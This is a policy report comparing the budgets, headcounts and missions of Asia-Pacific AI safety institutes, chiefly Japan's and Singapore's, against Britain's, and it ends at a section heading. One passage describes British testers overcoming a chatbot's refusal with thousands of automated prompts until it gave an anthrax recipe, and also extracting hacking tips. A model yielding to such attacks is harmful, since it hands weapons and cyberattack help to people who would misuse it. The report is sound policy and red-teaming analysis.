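# Budgets and staffing of the AI safety institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India

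## What the institutes were asked to do and how their resources are counted

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests the risks of AI systems and advises the government about them. Most cannot compel a company to do anything. Britain announced the first in November 2023. By early 2026, five Asia-Pacific governments had either set up an institute or given the title to an existing body: Japan in February 2024, Singapore in May 2024, South Korea in November 2024, India in January 2025, and Australia, which announced its institute in November 2025 and opened it in 2026.

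Most of the five countries placed their institute inside a host body, meaning an existing agency, research institute, university centre or ministry whose payroll, rules and often staff the institute uses. This makes an institute quick and cheap to start, but its real size is hard to establish because its figures tend to include the host's people and money. Size is also hard to interpret without knowing the institute's task, since a few officials can write a guide to using AI safely, whereas testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make weapons takes a laboratory.

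### From Bletchley to the International Network

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the British institute at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The idea went back to a meeting earlier that year at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted in 2024 that by the next summit, in Seoul that May, the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the European Union had an AI Office with a safety unit.

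Much of what leaders agreed in Seoul repeated what was agreed at the first summit, in Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* traced the calls for closer international cooperation, responsible use and risk-based governance to Bletchley, along with the plan to develop a network of scientific research bodies. Two texts dated 21 May 2024 added an explicit endorsement of institutes. In one of them, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU wrote that they "support" one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions", and "strive" to promote cooperation between them.

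The annex to that declaration, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is more detailed but no more binding. The signatories expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety and listed steps they "may" take: strengthening each other's capacity for research, testing and guidance, sharing information about models "as appropriate", monitoring harms and incidents, building evaluations and data sets together, and setting up shared technical resources. They described the international network as a "shared ambition". Neither text contains a budget, a staffing figure or a minimum standard of capability, and neither obliges a signatory to found an institute.

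Publicity at the time used firmer language than the texts. According to the announcement as published by UKTIN, a British telecoms innovation network, the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network".

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia signed both texts. India signed neither, although its minister joined the wider AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) a day later. The same four countries belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024 on American initiative. India does not, although the network held its fifth meeting there in February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. In July 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) listed ten members: the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South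 Korea and Japan, with Britain as coordinator. The list omits Germany and Italy, which had signed the Statement of Intent, and includes Kenya, which had not.

The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, when members meeting in San Diego agreed to call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The institutes of its two largest founders had already dropped the word. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. DSIT, the British science ministry, explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious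 crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the British institute further towards the more expensive kinds of work.

### Guidance, benchmarks and pre-deployment evaluation

The Seoul signatories described institutes' work on "commercially and publicly available" AI systems as research, testing "and/or" guidance. An institute that only writes guidance, or only tests products already on sale, fits that description. The description does not mention testing models before release, the work that made the British institute famous.

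Guidance is the cheapest of these missions. It covers handbooks for companies, checklists for evaluators and advice to standards committees, and it needs a small group of well-informed people with time to consult industry. An institute can also end up limited to guidance without choosing to be. In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office concluded in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the Japanese institute, that shortages of staff and money had left the institute producing, in effect, only guides for companies.

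Running benchmarks on public models costs more. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone who can buy access to a model, or download it, can run a benchmark on it without asking the developer. The institute needs engineers, moderate computing power and people to write and check the test items, including native speakers if it wants to test in several languages. It can hand much of this work to universities or contractors, or share it with other institutes, as the network's members have done in joint tests. The drawback is that the public already has the model when the results come in.

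Evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before deployment is a different kind of work. The British institute's daily work gives an idea of what it involves. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the system refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe with a list of equipment. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Other staff measured how fast models could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

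Work of this kind has four requirements, and money buys only some of them.

The scarcest resource is probably staff. The institute needs people who can attack a model and people who can judge whether its answers would help a poisoner or a hacker, and AI companies want many of the same people. At the British institute, pay below the senior leadership goes up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reported that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there.

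Computing power comes next, because automated attacks and long agent tasks use a lot of it. Japan's Cabinet Office said that foreign institutes had dedicated test beds and computing resources that Japan's institute lacked.

An institute also needs secure facilities, because it handles trade secrets such as unreleased models and dangerous information such as a working recipe for anthrax. The British institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Japan plans to bring its institute's information under the national security-clearance system.

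The last requirement is an access agreement with the developer. The British institute has no regulatory power, so it can test unreleased models only because companies let it. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the British institute was the only non-American government body to receive access, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Even when companies grant access, they do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their models. The US government may also have a say in access. The institute's evaluations of the latest models followed work with both the developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026). A country could therefore pay for the staff, the computers and the locked rooms and still have nothing to test.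 A shortage of staff is at least as likely to be the obstacle, since a developer has little reason to give an unreleased model to an institute with nobody to examine it.

Not all governments want the third mission. Japan's Cabinet Office sorted the world's institutes by strategy. In its classification, Britain and the United States build the ability to evaluate inside government, the EU works through law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and the research community. If so, a small budget in Singapore or South Korea may suit the institute's purpose. A smaller budget than Britain's is a shortcoming only where a government has told its institute to do what the British one does.

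### The British yardstick

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Larger published figures cover longer or unstated periods. The initial budget was £100 million. The government's Spending Review of June 2025 then set aside £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At the current rate, that would last a little over three and a half years. In May 2026, the New York Times reported a total of £360 million in government money.

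In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirmed that the sum was in the Budget. The Treasury did not say what period the money would cover, though in the same release it spread another institute's funding over three years. If the £120 million also covered three years, British spending would rise to about £106 million a year. Until the government publishes a yearly split, £66 million is the safer figure. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, according to Mint's September 2026 opinion column *AI oversight*.

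The headcount is less certain. Japan's Cabinet Office reported that the British institute had over 200 staff as of September 2025, including 90 experts, and a target of 300. The Japan AI Safety Institute also put the number at about 200 in March 2026, but two months later The New York Times wrote of "roughly 100 employees". British sources do not quite resolve the conflict because they count only technical staff. The institute claims more than 100 and mentions policy, operations and strategy teams without giving their size. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), also spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The newspaper's figure most likely covers technical staff alone. That would give the institute around 200 people, rather more than half of them technical by late 2026, on £66 million a year.

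If 200 people all earned the £145,000 ceiling, their pay would come to £29 million, less than half of such a budget, before employer's costs and the higher salaries of a few leaders. The rest has to cover grants to outside researchers, contracts, equipment and testing. An institute whose budget covers little beyond salaries cannot do the same work, however good its staff.

### Rules for counting money and people

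Comparisons between institutes easily go wrong, even in official documents. In its April 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office compared the Japanese, British and American institutes using a different kind of funding figure for each. It listed an initial £100 million for Britain, $10 million a year for the United States, and ¥380 million for Japan from a supplementary budget, which is extra spending that a legislature approves during a fiscal year, usually as a one-off.

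An announced sum is what a minister or party intends to spend, while an appropriation is money that a legislature has approved for a stated period. An announced sum may shrink, or be spread over more years than the headline suggests, before it is appropriated, so a multi-year total needs to be divided by its number of years before it is compared with an annual budget.

Whether money is one-off or recurring matters most for hiring. An institute can use a single large grant to buy computers or pay a contractor to build a testing tool, but it can't easily fund permanent posts that way, because the salaries would continue after the grant ran out.

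The comparison should include only money that an institute controls or that its host has formally set aside for it, because a research organisation may spend a hundred times what its safety institute does. The British institute benefits from priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but that money belongs to other programmes. Spending figures can also understate what an institute costs, when its host provides offices and accountants free of charge.

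Staff give the institutes different amounts of their time. Dedicated staff work only for the institute. Secondees are on loan from another organisation for a fixed term, so they may work full-time but will normally leave. People with concurrent posts also hold another job and count in the headcount of both organisations. Japan's figure of 31 staff in the April 2026 plan includes concurrent posts from the institute's host agency and from RIKEN, a national research institute. The Japanese institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information. This slows the institute down, which offsets some of the time that part-time staff contribute.

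Take an invented institute that reports 30 staff:

| Group | People | Share of the working week | Full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff | 6 | all of it | 6.0 |
| Secondees | 4 | all of it | 4.0 |
| Concurrent posts | 16 | one day in five | 3.2 |
| Outside advisers | 4 | half a day | 0.4 |
| Total | 30 | | 13.6 |

The 30 people do the work of fewer than 14 full-time staff. Only ten work there full-time, and if four of those ten handle contracts, meetings and correspondence with ministries, six are left to test models. The 16 with concurrent posts also appear in the host's headcount, so adding the two organisations' figures together counts them twice. When the secondees return to their employers after a year or two, the institute has six full-time staff, including administrators, until it finds replacements.

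## Japan from February 2024 to late 2025: about thirty people inside the IPA

In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced that Japan would have an AI safety institute. The government launched it on 14 February 2024. The institute, which shortens its English name to J-AISI, noted in an overview of its work that it was the third in the world, after the British and American ones (J-AISI, 2025).

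Instead of creating a new agency, the government placed the institute's secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. It also added committees of officials and researchers from other organizations. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy between ministries, sets the institute's direction.

The Cabinet Office's founding paper, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), set out three provisional duties for the institute: to research and draft standards for safety evaluation, which included looking into a test environment for AI; to study how to carry out such evaluations; and to work with institutes abroad. Testing models was not among them, although an appendix described the British institute as a body that would both develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations.

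Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's secretary general, described it in July 2024 as a behind-the-scenes organisation that gave the authorities technical support and did not regulate anyone (Hiramoto 2024, *AI 規制について*, the report of a seminar talk). It had deliberately left its scope open so that it could adjust to events abroad and to companies' needs. At the time, it was busiest exchanging views with foreign governments and large technology companies.

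About thirty people could reasonably take on duties like these. The difficulty came when the government later began to judge the institute against the British institute's work.

### How the "virtual organization" takes decisions

Ten government bodies took part at the launch, including the National Security Secretariat, the police and the defence ministry. The ministries for health, agriculture and transport had joined by March 2025. J-AISI counts these thirteen bodies as twelve because two belong to the Cabinet Secretariat. Five related organisations also take part. They are IPA itself and four research institutes: NICT (communications technology), RIKEN (natural sciences and supercomputing), NII (informatics) and AIST (industrial technology).

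The Cabinet Office convenes a liaison conference of senior officials and heads of the research institutes to set policy. The conference planned to meet two or three times a year. It first met on 29 February 2024. It met again on 18 June, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *関係府省庁等連絡会議（第２回）議事要旨* (2024). The next formal meeting was nine months later, on 26 March 2025, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025).

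A steering committee chaired by the institute's director discusses the institute's own plans. The March 2025 rules, J-AISI's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), give it 26 seats, nearly as many as the institute has staff. The director holds one seat, officials from the ministries and agencies hold 20, and the research institutes and IPA together hold five. The communications and transport ministries each send three people.

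Both the founding paper and the 2025 rules call for the committee to meet about once a month. It fell behind at the start, holding its second meeting on 4 June, almost four months after the launch, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's slides of October 2024. A smaller board meets about once a week. It consists of secretariat staff and the committee members from the Cabinet Office and the ministries for communications, education and the economy. Some of the secretariat's few staff also spend time on paperwork for the committee, the board and any subcommittees, which oversee the secretariat's work.

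To test a new model with a foreign partner under these rules, the institute's secretariat would probably raise the idea at the weekly board and then, if it was important enough, at the monthly committee. Because the project was international, the secretariat would also have to consult the ministries about its position beforehand and report the results to them promptly afterwards. If the ministries needed to reconcile their views, the secretariat would have to ask the Cabinet Office for help. Any question of government policy would go to the liaison conference, which might not meet for months.

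The Japan AI Safety Institute said in its annual report of March 2026 that this structure was one reason it found it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly". It cited the number of related organisations, the several layers of governance and its members' differing rules for handling information. The differing rules matter a good deal for testing, since developers are unlikely to give trade secrets to a group with no common way of protecting them. The institute also noted that AI products now change every month or every quarter. By contrast, it said, Britain put its institute inside a ministry so that one organisation could decide on both policy and technology.

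The many meetings did not cover everything. In March 2026, the Cabinet Office consulted ministries, experts and research institutes. Its April plan records one participant's concern that Japan had no forum for working out its position in international cooperation on AI safety.

### Thirty-one people, some of them part-time

The institute had 25 or 26 staff in July 2024, when Hiramoto said it was still recruiting. If the Cabinet Office's figure of 31 is comparable, the institute had grown by only five or six people by early 2026.

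The Cabinet Office did not say how many of the 31 were dedicated staff, secondees or people with concurrent posts. J-AISI wrote in 2025 that its secretariat included "many seconded personnel" from government and private companies, and in March 2026 it reported a total of about 30 full-time and part-time staff. The full-time equivalent must be lower than 31, but by an unknown amount.

The thirty or so people work in six teams, which cover planning, evaluation frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI in industry. The institute began with five teams and later added the industry team to run its working groups with companies. The technology team develops evaluation methods and test environments, and the security team studies attacks on AI systems. If staff were split evenly, each team would have about five people, so about ten would have worked on anything close to testing.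 Some of them may have been part-time.

The part-time arrangement includes senior leaders. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024), the director, Akiko Murakami, told the first liaison conference that she would hold the post alongside her job as chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. By June 2025 she was chief data officer of both the insurer and its parent group, Sompo Holdings. Hiramoto has headed IPA's Digital Infrastructure Centre since 2023 and also became secretary general and deputy director in 2024. The second deputy director, Hideyuki Teraoka, is a career official whose previous post was at the government's cybersecurity centre.

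Murakami presented her career as an advantage, saying that she had researched AI at IBM, then developed software, and now used AI at an insurance company, and could draw on contacts from all three. This is a good argument for leading a body that writes guidance for companies, but it is less convincing for one that has to recruit scarce engineers and negotiate access to unreleased models, because those tasks could easily fill a director's whole week.

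At the same meeting, Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, asked the ministries and research institutes to help staff the institute. In December 2025, as prime minister, she told her ministers to aim for 200 staff.

### ¥380 million and no visible regular budget

The Cabinet Office gave only one figure for the institute's funding in this period, ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, this is about £1.9 million, or 3% of what the British institute gets in a year. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because IPA and RIKEN presumably still pay the people who hold concurrent posts, and the ¥380 million does not include those costs. If the supplementary budget had to cover all 31 people, it would provide about ¥12 million per person for salaries, computers and contracts combined.

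No separate line for the institute can be identified in the regular budget. The Cabinet Office's summary of AI spending for fiscal 2025, *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, names the institute as the central body for AI safety but gives no amount for it. The heading for the safety and security of AI came to ¥600 million, or 0.3% of the ¥196.9 billion total for AI. The three programmes listed under that heading all belong to the communications ministry and add up to ¥240 million: a study of AI governance, a survey of false information online, and a digital literacy campaign.

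The institute may have received some of the other ¥360 million or none of it. The Cabinet Office left out of its totals any programme whose AI component it could not separate, and that could easily include money for the institute within IPA's general funding. For fiscal 2024, the same summary gives only the total for all AI programmes, ¥117.6 billion.

The summary also shows that the education ministry had ¥820 million in fiscal 2025 for a research centre on the transparency and reliability of generative AI models, more than twice the institute's supplementary budget. Japan was therefore funding work to make models safer through research programmes that the institute did not control. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed stable funding for the institute among the matters it had to consider.

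### Guides, a contracted tool and borrowed data sets

The institute did what its founders had asked for, not much later than planned. Its first tasks concerned two voluntary documents, the AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards institute NIST and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries published in April 2024. The institute translated the American framework and wrote two "crosswalks", which show how the terms and provisions of the two documents correspond. It then wrote a guide to evaluation and another to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The planned dates below come from the founding paper, except the second crosswalk's, which comes from Hiramoto's talk. The publication dates come from J-AISI.

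| Document | Planned date (2024) | Publication date (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the American framework | end of March | 4 July |
| First crosswalk, on terminology | end of May | 30 April |
| Guide to evaluation | July | 18 September |
| Second crosswalk, item by item | August | 18 September |
| Guide to red teaming | August | 25 September |

Delays of one to three months are unremarkable for an office that had started full operation only in April. The evaluation guide covers the kinds of risk to look for, sample test items, and who should evaluate a system and when. The red-teaming guide explains how to organise, plan and carry out an attack exercise and what to do with the results. The institute revised both in March 2025. It added material on models that handle more than text to the evaluation guide, and detailed procedures and reports to the red-teaming guide, based on practical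 work with a prototype AI system rather than a frontier model.

In March 2025 the institute published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, compiled from academic papers and other publications, which the communications ministry used as reference material for its own panel on AI security. It also published a guidebook on data quality that month. Early in 2026 it added advice on responding to AI incidents and guides for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. Its standards team did secretarial work for international committees on AI standards and chaired the drafting of two Japanese standards. Such work suited the institute's resources because it depends more on a few well-connected specialists than on computing power.

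The institute came closest to a testing capability with its "AI safety evaluation environment", a software tool it released in September 2025. The tool turns the two guides into test items and data sets that a company can run against its own AI system. The institute had found that many companies lacked the specialised knowledge to turn a guide into a test, so it published the source code and data for them to adapt. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements, and the institute planned to work out specific proposals from fiscal 2026.

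The institute wrote in its annual report that "we developed" the tool. According to the Cabinet Office, the institute contracted the development out to NEC, a Japanese electronics company, and others, and released the result under its own name. A public body need not write its own software, but the contractor gains the experience of building and adjusting the tool, and an institute that wants to examine unfamiliar models needs that experience among its own staff.

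NII created data sets for making the output of Japanese-language models safer and more appropriate. The institute supplied them to other countries in its own name, which gave Japan something useful to offer abroad. Japan also took part in the International Network's multilingual tests. In October 2025 the institute brought developers together to build shared Japanese safety benchmarks, but their subcommittees spent the rest of the fiscal year on design principles and sample data.

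On 29 October 2025 the institute also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. They agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where the technology was going. The Cabinet Office's list of the memorandum's main points does not include access to unreleased models.

### The Cabinet Office's verdict

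In early 2026 the Cabinet Office assessed the institute bluntly in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a set of slides responding to proposals from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. It repeated the assessment with small changes in its April plan.

According to the slides, the institute did not have enough resources or staff for technical research on evaluation, so, unlike the institutes of other leading countries, it had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models.

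The institute had also not evaluated models for national security or cybersecurity risks. It had not checked whether they contained deliberate malfunctions, steered users towards particular ideas, or had backdoors, which are hidden ways to take control of a system or change its behaviour. A government that uses AI from foreign suppliers has good reason to check for these problems, and publishing a guide for companies does not do that.

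The Cabinet Office also found that Japan's research institutes had knowledge of AI safety, but the AI Safety Institute had failed to become their "control tower". It merely used what NICT, AIST, NII, RIKEN and IPA produced, and had only recently begun to give contracts to companies.

In the earlier slides, the Cabinet Office blamed the shortage of staff and money only for the institute's failure to produce anything besides guides for companies, but in April it presented the shortage as the background to all of the failings. This later explanation suited an office that had just obtained ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute. The shortage explains some of the failings better than others. An institute cannot test models without engineers and computers, but having more of both would not by itself give it authority over researchers at RIKEN or NICT.

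The Cabinet Office was also judging an arrangement it had made itself. It had drawn up the institute's duties in 2024 without including model evaluation, and it ran the conference that set policy. Calling the output "only" guides is also a little unfair, given the institute's work on standards and its working groups with industry. But the institute agrees with the main point. In its annual report, it listed an in-house ability to evaluate AI among its future tasks and wrote that it would "start building" an environment for third-party evaluation.

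Earlier and outside descriptions of the institute were more favourable. In *海外との取組状況の比較* (J-AISI, June 2024), the institute compared itself with its foreign counterparts. It acknowledged that Britain emphasised testing and had already begun to test AI systems, but said that Japan was not behind and was ahead in some respects. As evidence it cited tools and machine-learning quality guidelines that AIST had developed. That may have been true of Japan as a country, but it did not mean that the institute itself could test AI systems.

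*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, grouped the Japanese institute with the British and American ones as technical government institutions. This describes their purpose well enough, but not their capacity. As late as July 2026, an OECD analyst's database entry, *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), credited the institute with "conducting model evaluation studies". Its overview names no such study and may be referring to the International Network's joint tests. The Cabinet Office's account deserves more weight because the office knew the institute better and gave specific examples.

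### Pay limits and the case for a hub

In its annual report, the institute attributed its small size to a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, and to restrictions on the treatment of civil servants that made recruiting harder. It said it was actively trying to recruit but gave no salary figures. The government evidently agreed, because early in 2026 it began changing IPA's pay rules so that the institute could offer higher and more flexible salaries. Until then, the institute could have spent a larger budget more easily on contracts and computers than on experts.

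The pay limits also strengthen the case for the model that Japan chose. If a public body cannot outbid companies for engineers, it can at least work with researchers whom other public bodies already employ. AIST had worked on machine-learning quality for years, NII could build Japanese data sets, and the head of RIKEN's computing centre sits on the steering committee. A small secretariat can connect such people at little cost and without setting up a rival laboratory. It can also ask a dozen ministries at once to use the same guidance, which would be harder for a self-contained laboratory.

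This arrangement works only if the partners do work that the hub needs and would not otherwise get, and they did so too rarely. Under the founding paper, partners were to register relevant projects with the institute, which would publicise them together, so the emphasis from the start was on presenting existing research rather than commissioning new work. The institute presented a draft partnership agreement to the liaison conference in June 2024, but the Cabinet Office did not release the text. In the March 2026 consultation, a participant was still asking for a regular forum where the partner institutes could speak frankly to one another. In its April plan, the Cabinet Office responded by proposing to create one, to map the partners' existing work so that the institute could look for gaps, and to revise the partnership agreements if necessary.

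## Singapore since May 2024: an existing university centre named as the institute

On 22 May 2024, a day after the leaders' meeting in Seoul, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state body that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, named the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as the country's AI safety institute, according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre was less than two years old but already had a director, a grant and doctoral students, so the institute could start without waiting for them. The S$50 million grant is easily mistaken for the institute's own budget, but it also had to pay for the centre's other work.

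### What the S$50 million pays for

The government promised the money almost three years before the designation. In July 2021 the communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced that IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which administers state research funding, would invest S$50 million over five years in "digital trust capabilities", as The Edge Singapore reported. In June 2022 she said the money would go to a new centre at NTU, according to the website of EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. The grant began on 1 October 2022.

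The new centre's subject was "trust technologies", and the article's main example was privacy protection. The centre divides the subject into four areas:

- analysing sensitive data without exposing it
- verifying digital identities and assets
- making computation trustworthy when it is spread over many machines
- evaluating whether digital products and services deserve trust, which includes checking AI systems for fairness

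Only the last is close to what an AI safety institute does. In November 2026 the Digital Trust Centre still listed all four on its website. The site also featured two joint laboratories, one with Mastercard on cybersecurity and one with the payments company Ant International on privacy.

Lam Kwok Yan, the Digital Trust Centre's executive director, wrote in its *About Us* that the funders had invested the S$50 million "over the next five years". Divided evenly, that is S$10 million a year, or about US$7.9 million at the exchange rate of January 2026. The whole centre therefore gets somewhat less than the American institute's reported US$10 million. The centre uses this money to pay for research at several universities and institutes, grants for joint projects with companies, trial environments for businesses, its own engineers, and training.

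The institute can draw at most S$10 million from the grant in an average year. If the centre split this equally between its four areas, the one that includes AI evaluation would get S$2.5 million. This is only an illustration, because the centre's website has no breakdown and the designation may well have shifted spending towards AI. IMDA separately spends an unknown amount on AI safety. The institute has no published budget of its own.

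The government does not seem to have added any money when it designated the centre, or since. Two and a half years later, the centre still named the October 2022 grant as its funding and mentioned no other public money. The institute's research therefore had to fit within the existing programme, either by displacing other work or by including projects already under way.

The project list on the Digital Trust Centre's *About us*, the university's page about the institute, suggests that some of the second happened. It contains six projects, three at NTU, two at the state research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore, and states each project's relevance to the institute. Some are clearly relevant, such as a study of how to detect and reduce the risks of image-generating models. Another concerns "verifiable computation", which lets a user check that someone else's computer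 has done a calculation correctly, and its relevance is given as "Enhance LLM" (large language models). The institute's research topics are similarly mixed, including automated red teaming and the watermarking of AI-generated content, but also giving language models specialist knowledge, which makes a model more useful but not obviously safer.

### When the grant runs out

The Digital Trust Centre's five-year grant, counted from October 2022, ends on 30 September 2027. The most obvious possible source of a successor grant is the National AI Research and Development Plan, which Teo announced on 24 January 2026. The plan provides more than S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030, according to CNA's *Singapore to invest more than S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026). The money comes from two of the state's general research programmes, RIE2025 and RIE2030. RIE2025 also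 funds the Digital Trust Centre, so the S$1 billion could include part of the existing grant.

The plan covers fundamental research, applied research and talent. For fundamental research, the government will set up a small number of well-funded "research centres of excellence" in public research institutions. Their four priorities are "responsible AI", AI that uses less computing power and data, new methods of building AI, and general-purpose AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* described responsible AI as the design of systems that guard against malicious use, such as producing harmful content. Neither news report mentions the safety institute or any sum for it.

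A month after the announcement, a member of parliament, He Ting Ru, asked how the government would divide the money among the plan's three parts and on what principles. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that the funding was meant to sustain long-term investment, create value in high-impact areas and keep Singapore's research and talent competitive. The government could fund a safety institute under these aims but would not have to.

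The government should be able to afford to keep funding the centre. Continuing its grant at S$10 million a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030 would cost about S$33 million, or some 3% of the plan. The centre might also bid to host the research on responsible AI, since it sits in a public university and already works with the other research bodies. But a centre of excellence would pursue what Teo called "long-term, difficult questions", so the government would still need to pay for people to run tests and maintain tools. Researchers on fixed-term contracts will want to know about renewal well before September 2027.

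### IMDA in front, the university behind

It is not entirely clear whether the institute is the Digital Trust Centre alone or a partnership between the centre and IMDA. When Singapore and Britain agreed to cooperate on AI safety, GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* named the centre as Singapore's designated institute and IMDA as the government agency, the counterpart of Britain's science ministry. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, however, presents the institute as a partnership, with IMDA as the "overall government agency" that develops baseline policy, represents the institute abroad and works with the centre on the technical side.

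The arrangement gives each partner work it already knew how to do. IMDA can negotiate with foreign governments and turn research findings into advice for companies, which a university centre would struggle to do. The centre can employ researchers and supervise doctoral students, and has links to other laboratories. The chain of command is also shorter than in Japan.

This arrangement makes the staff as hard to count as the money. Neither the institute's website nor the centre's gives a headcount, and no public figure appears to exist elsewhere. IMDA officials who work on AI safety may have other duties, and it is unclear whether a professor who studies hallucination in language models under one of the centre's grants counts as working for the institute. Lam himself was NTU's associate vice-president of strategy and partnerships when the government chose him to lead the centre.

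The only figure in circulation is a 2022 target for the centre to train 100 "R&D talents" across the whole field of digital trust. It is not a count of safety testers on staff. Three doctoral students featured on the centre's website held scholarships from 2022 to 2026. One works on privacy in trustworthy AI, and one hopes for an academic career. Graduates like these give the institute more people it could recruit, but some will leave for universities and companies.

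### Tools, red-teaming challenges and private testers

When it was designated, the institute had four fields of work: testing and evaluation; the safe design, development and deployment of models; "content assurance", which deals with the risks of AI-generated material; and governance. By August 2026 it described its technical testing more narrowly, as multilingual and multicultural testing and the testing of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It had also begun to study effects on society, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots or habitually letting chatbots think for them.

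This is a sensible choice for an institute with modest resources in a multilingual country. A safety filter that works in English may fail in Malay or Tamil, and large developers have less reason than a Singaporean institute to look for such failures. The institute's listed tests include translating local safety benchmarks with Japan, checking with Canada whether a language model that grades other models' answers is consistent across languages, and examining with South Korea whether agents leak data during routine tasks. The institute has its own open-source evaluation tool, Moonshot, and Singapore leads some of the International Network's joint exercises. The institute's website does not mention tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

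The institute holds red-teaming challenges and workshops for partners in South-East Asia and the wider Asia-Pacific, both to train people in testing and to learn how risks differ between languages and situations. A challenge lets an institute use the knowledge of people it could not afford to employ permanently. A participant from Thailand, for example, would recognise a local slur or dangerous medical folklore that an engineer in Singapore would miss. The drawback is that a challenge is a one-off event, while models change every few months, so somebody has to turn the participants' discoveries into tests that the institute can repeat.

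Much of Singapore's other output comes from IMDA, whose work on testing predates the institute. IMDA and the country's data protection commission built AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own AI systems, and IMDA promoted it at the 2022 conference where Teo launched the Digital Trust Centre, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). An IMDA subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now sets AI standards with private companies.

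In January 2026 Singapore released a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and on 14 October IMDA announced another for agents. The second kit covers which tools an agent used, what information it looked at, whether it kept within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. The institute was involved in the second kit, but how much is uncertain. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) lists it among the bodies that IMDA consulted, along with other agencies and more than 20 companies that use or test agents. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the kit draws on the work of the institute and of a separate testing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. On either account, it would be wrong to credit the kit to the institute's budget alone.

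On the same day IMDA named the first five companies to pass the AI Verify Foundation's accreditation for third-party testers, including PwC Singapore and the testing firm Resaro. The foundation examines a company's technical competence, track record and finances, and accredits it for one year and for particular kinds of test. A business that wants an outside check of its chatbot can hire one of these firms. The state therefore does not have to employ enough people to test everyone's products, which may make accreditation the most economical part of the Singaporean approach, though it does little for models that only their developers can access.

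### Agreements without early access

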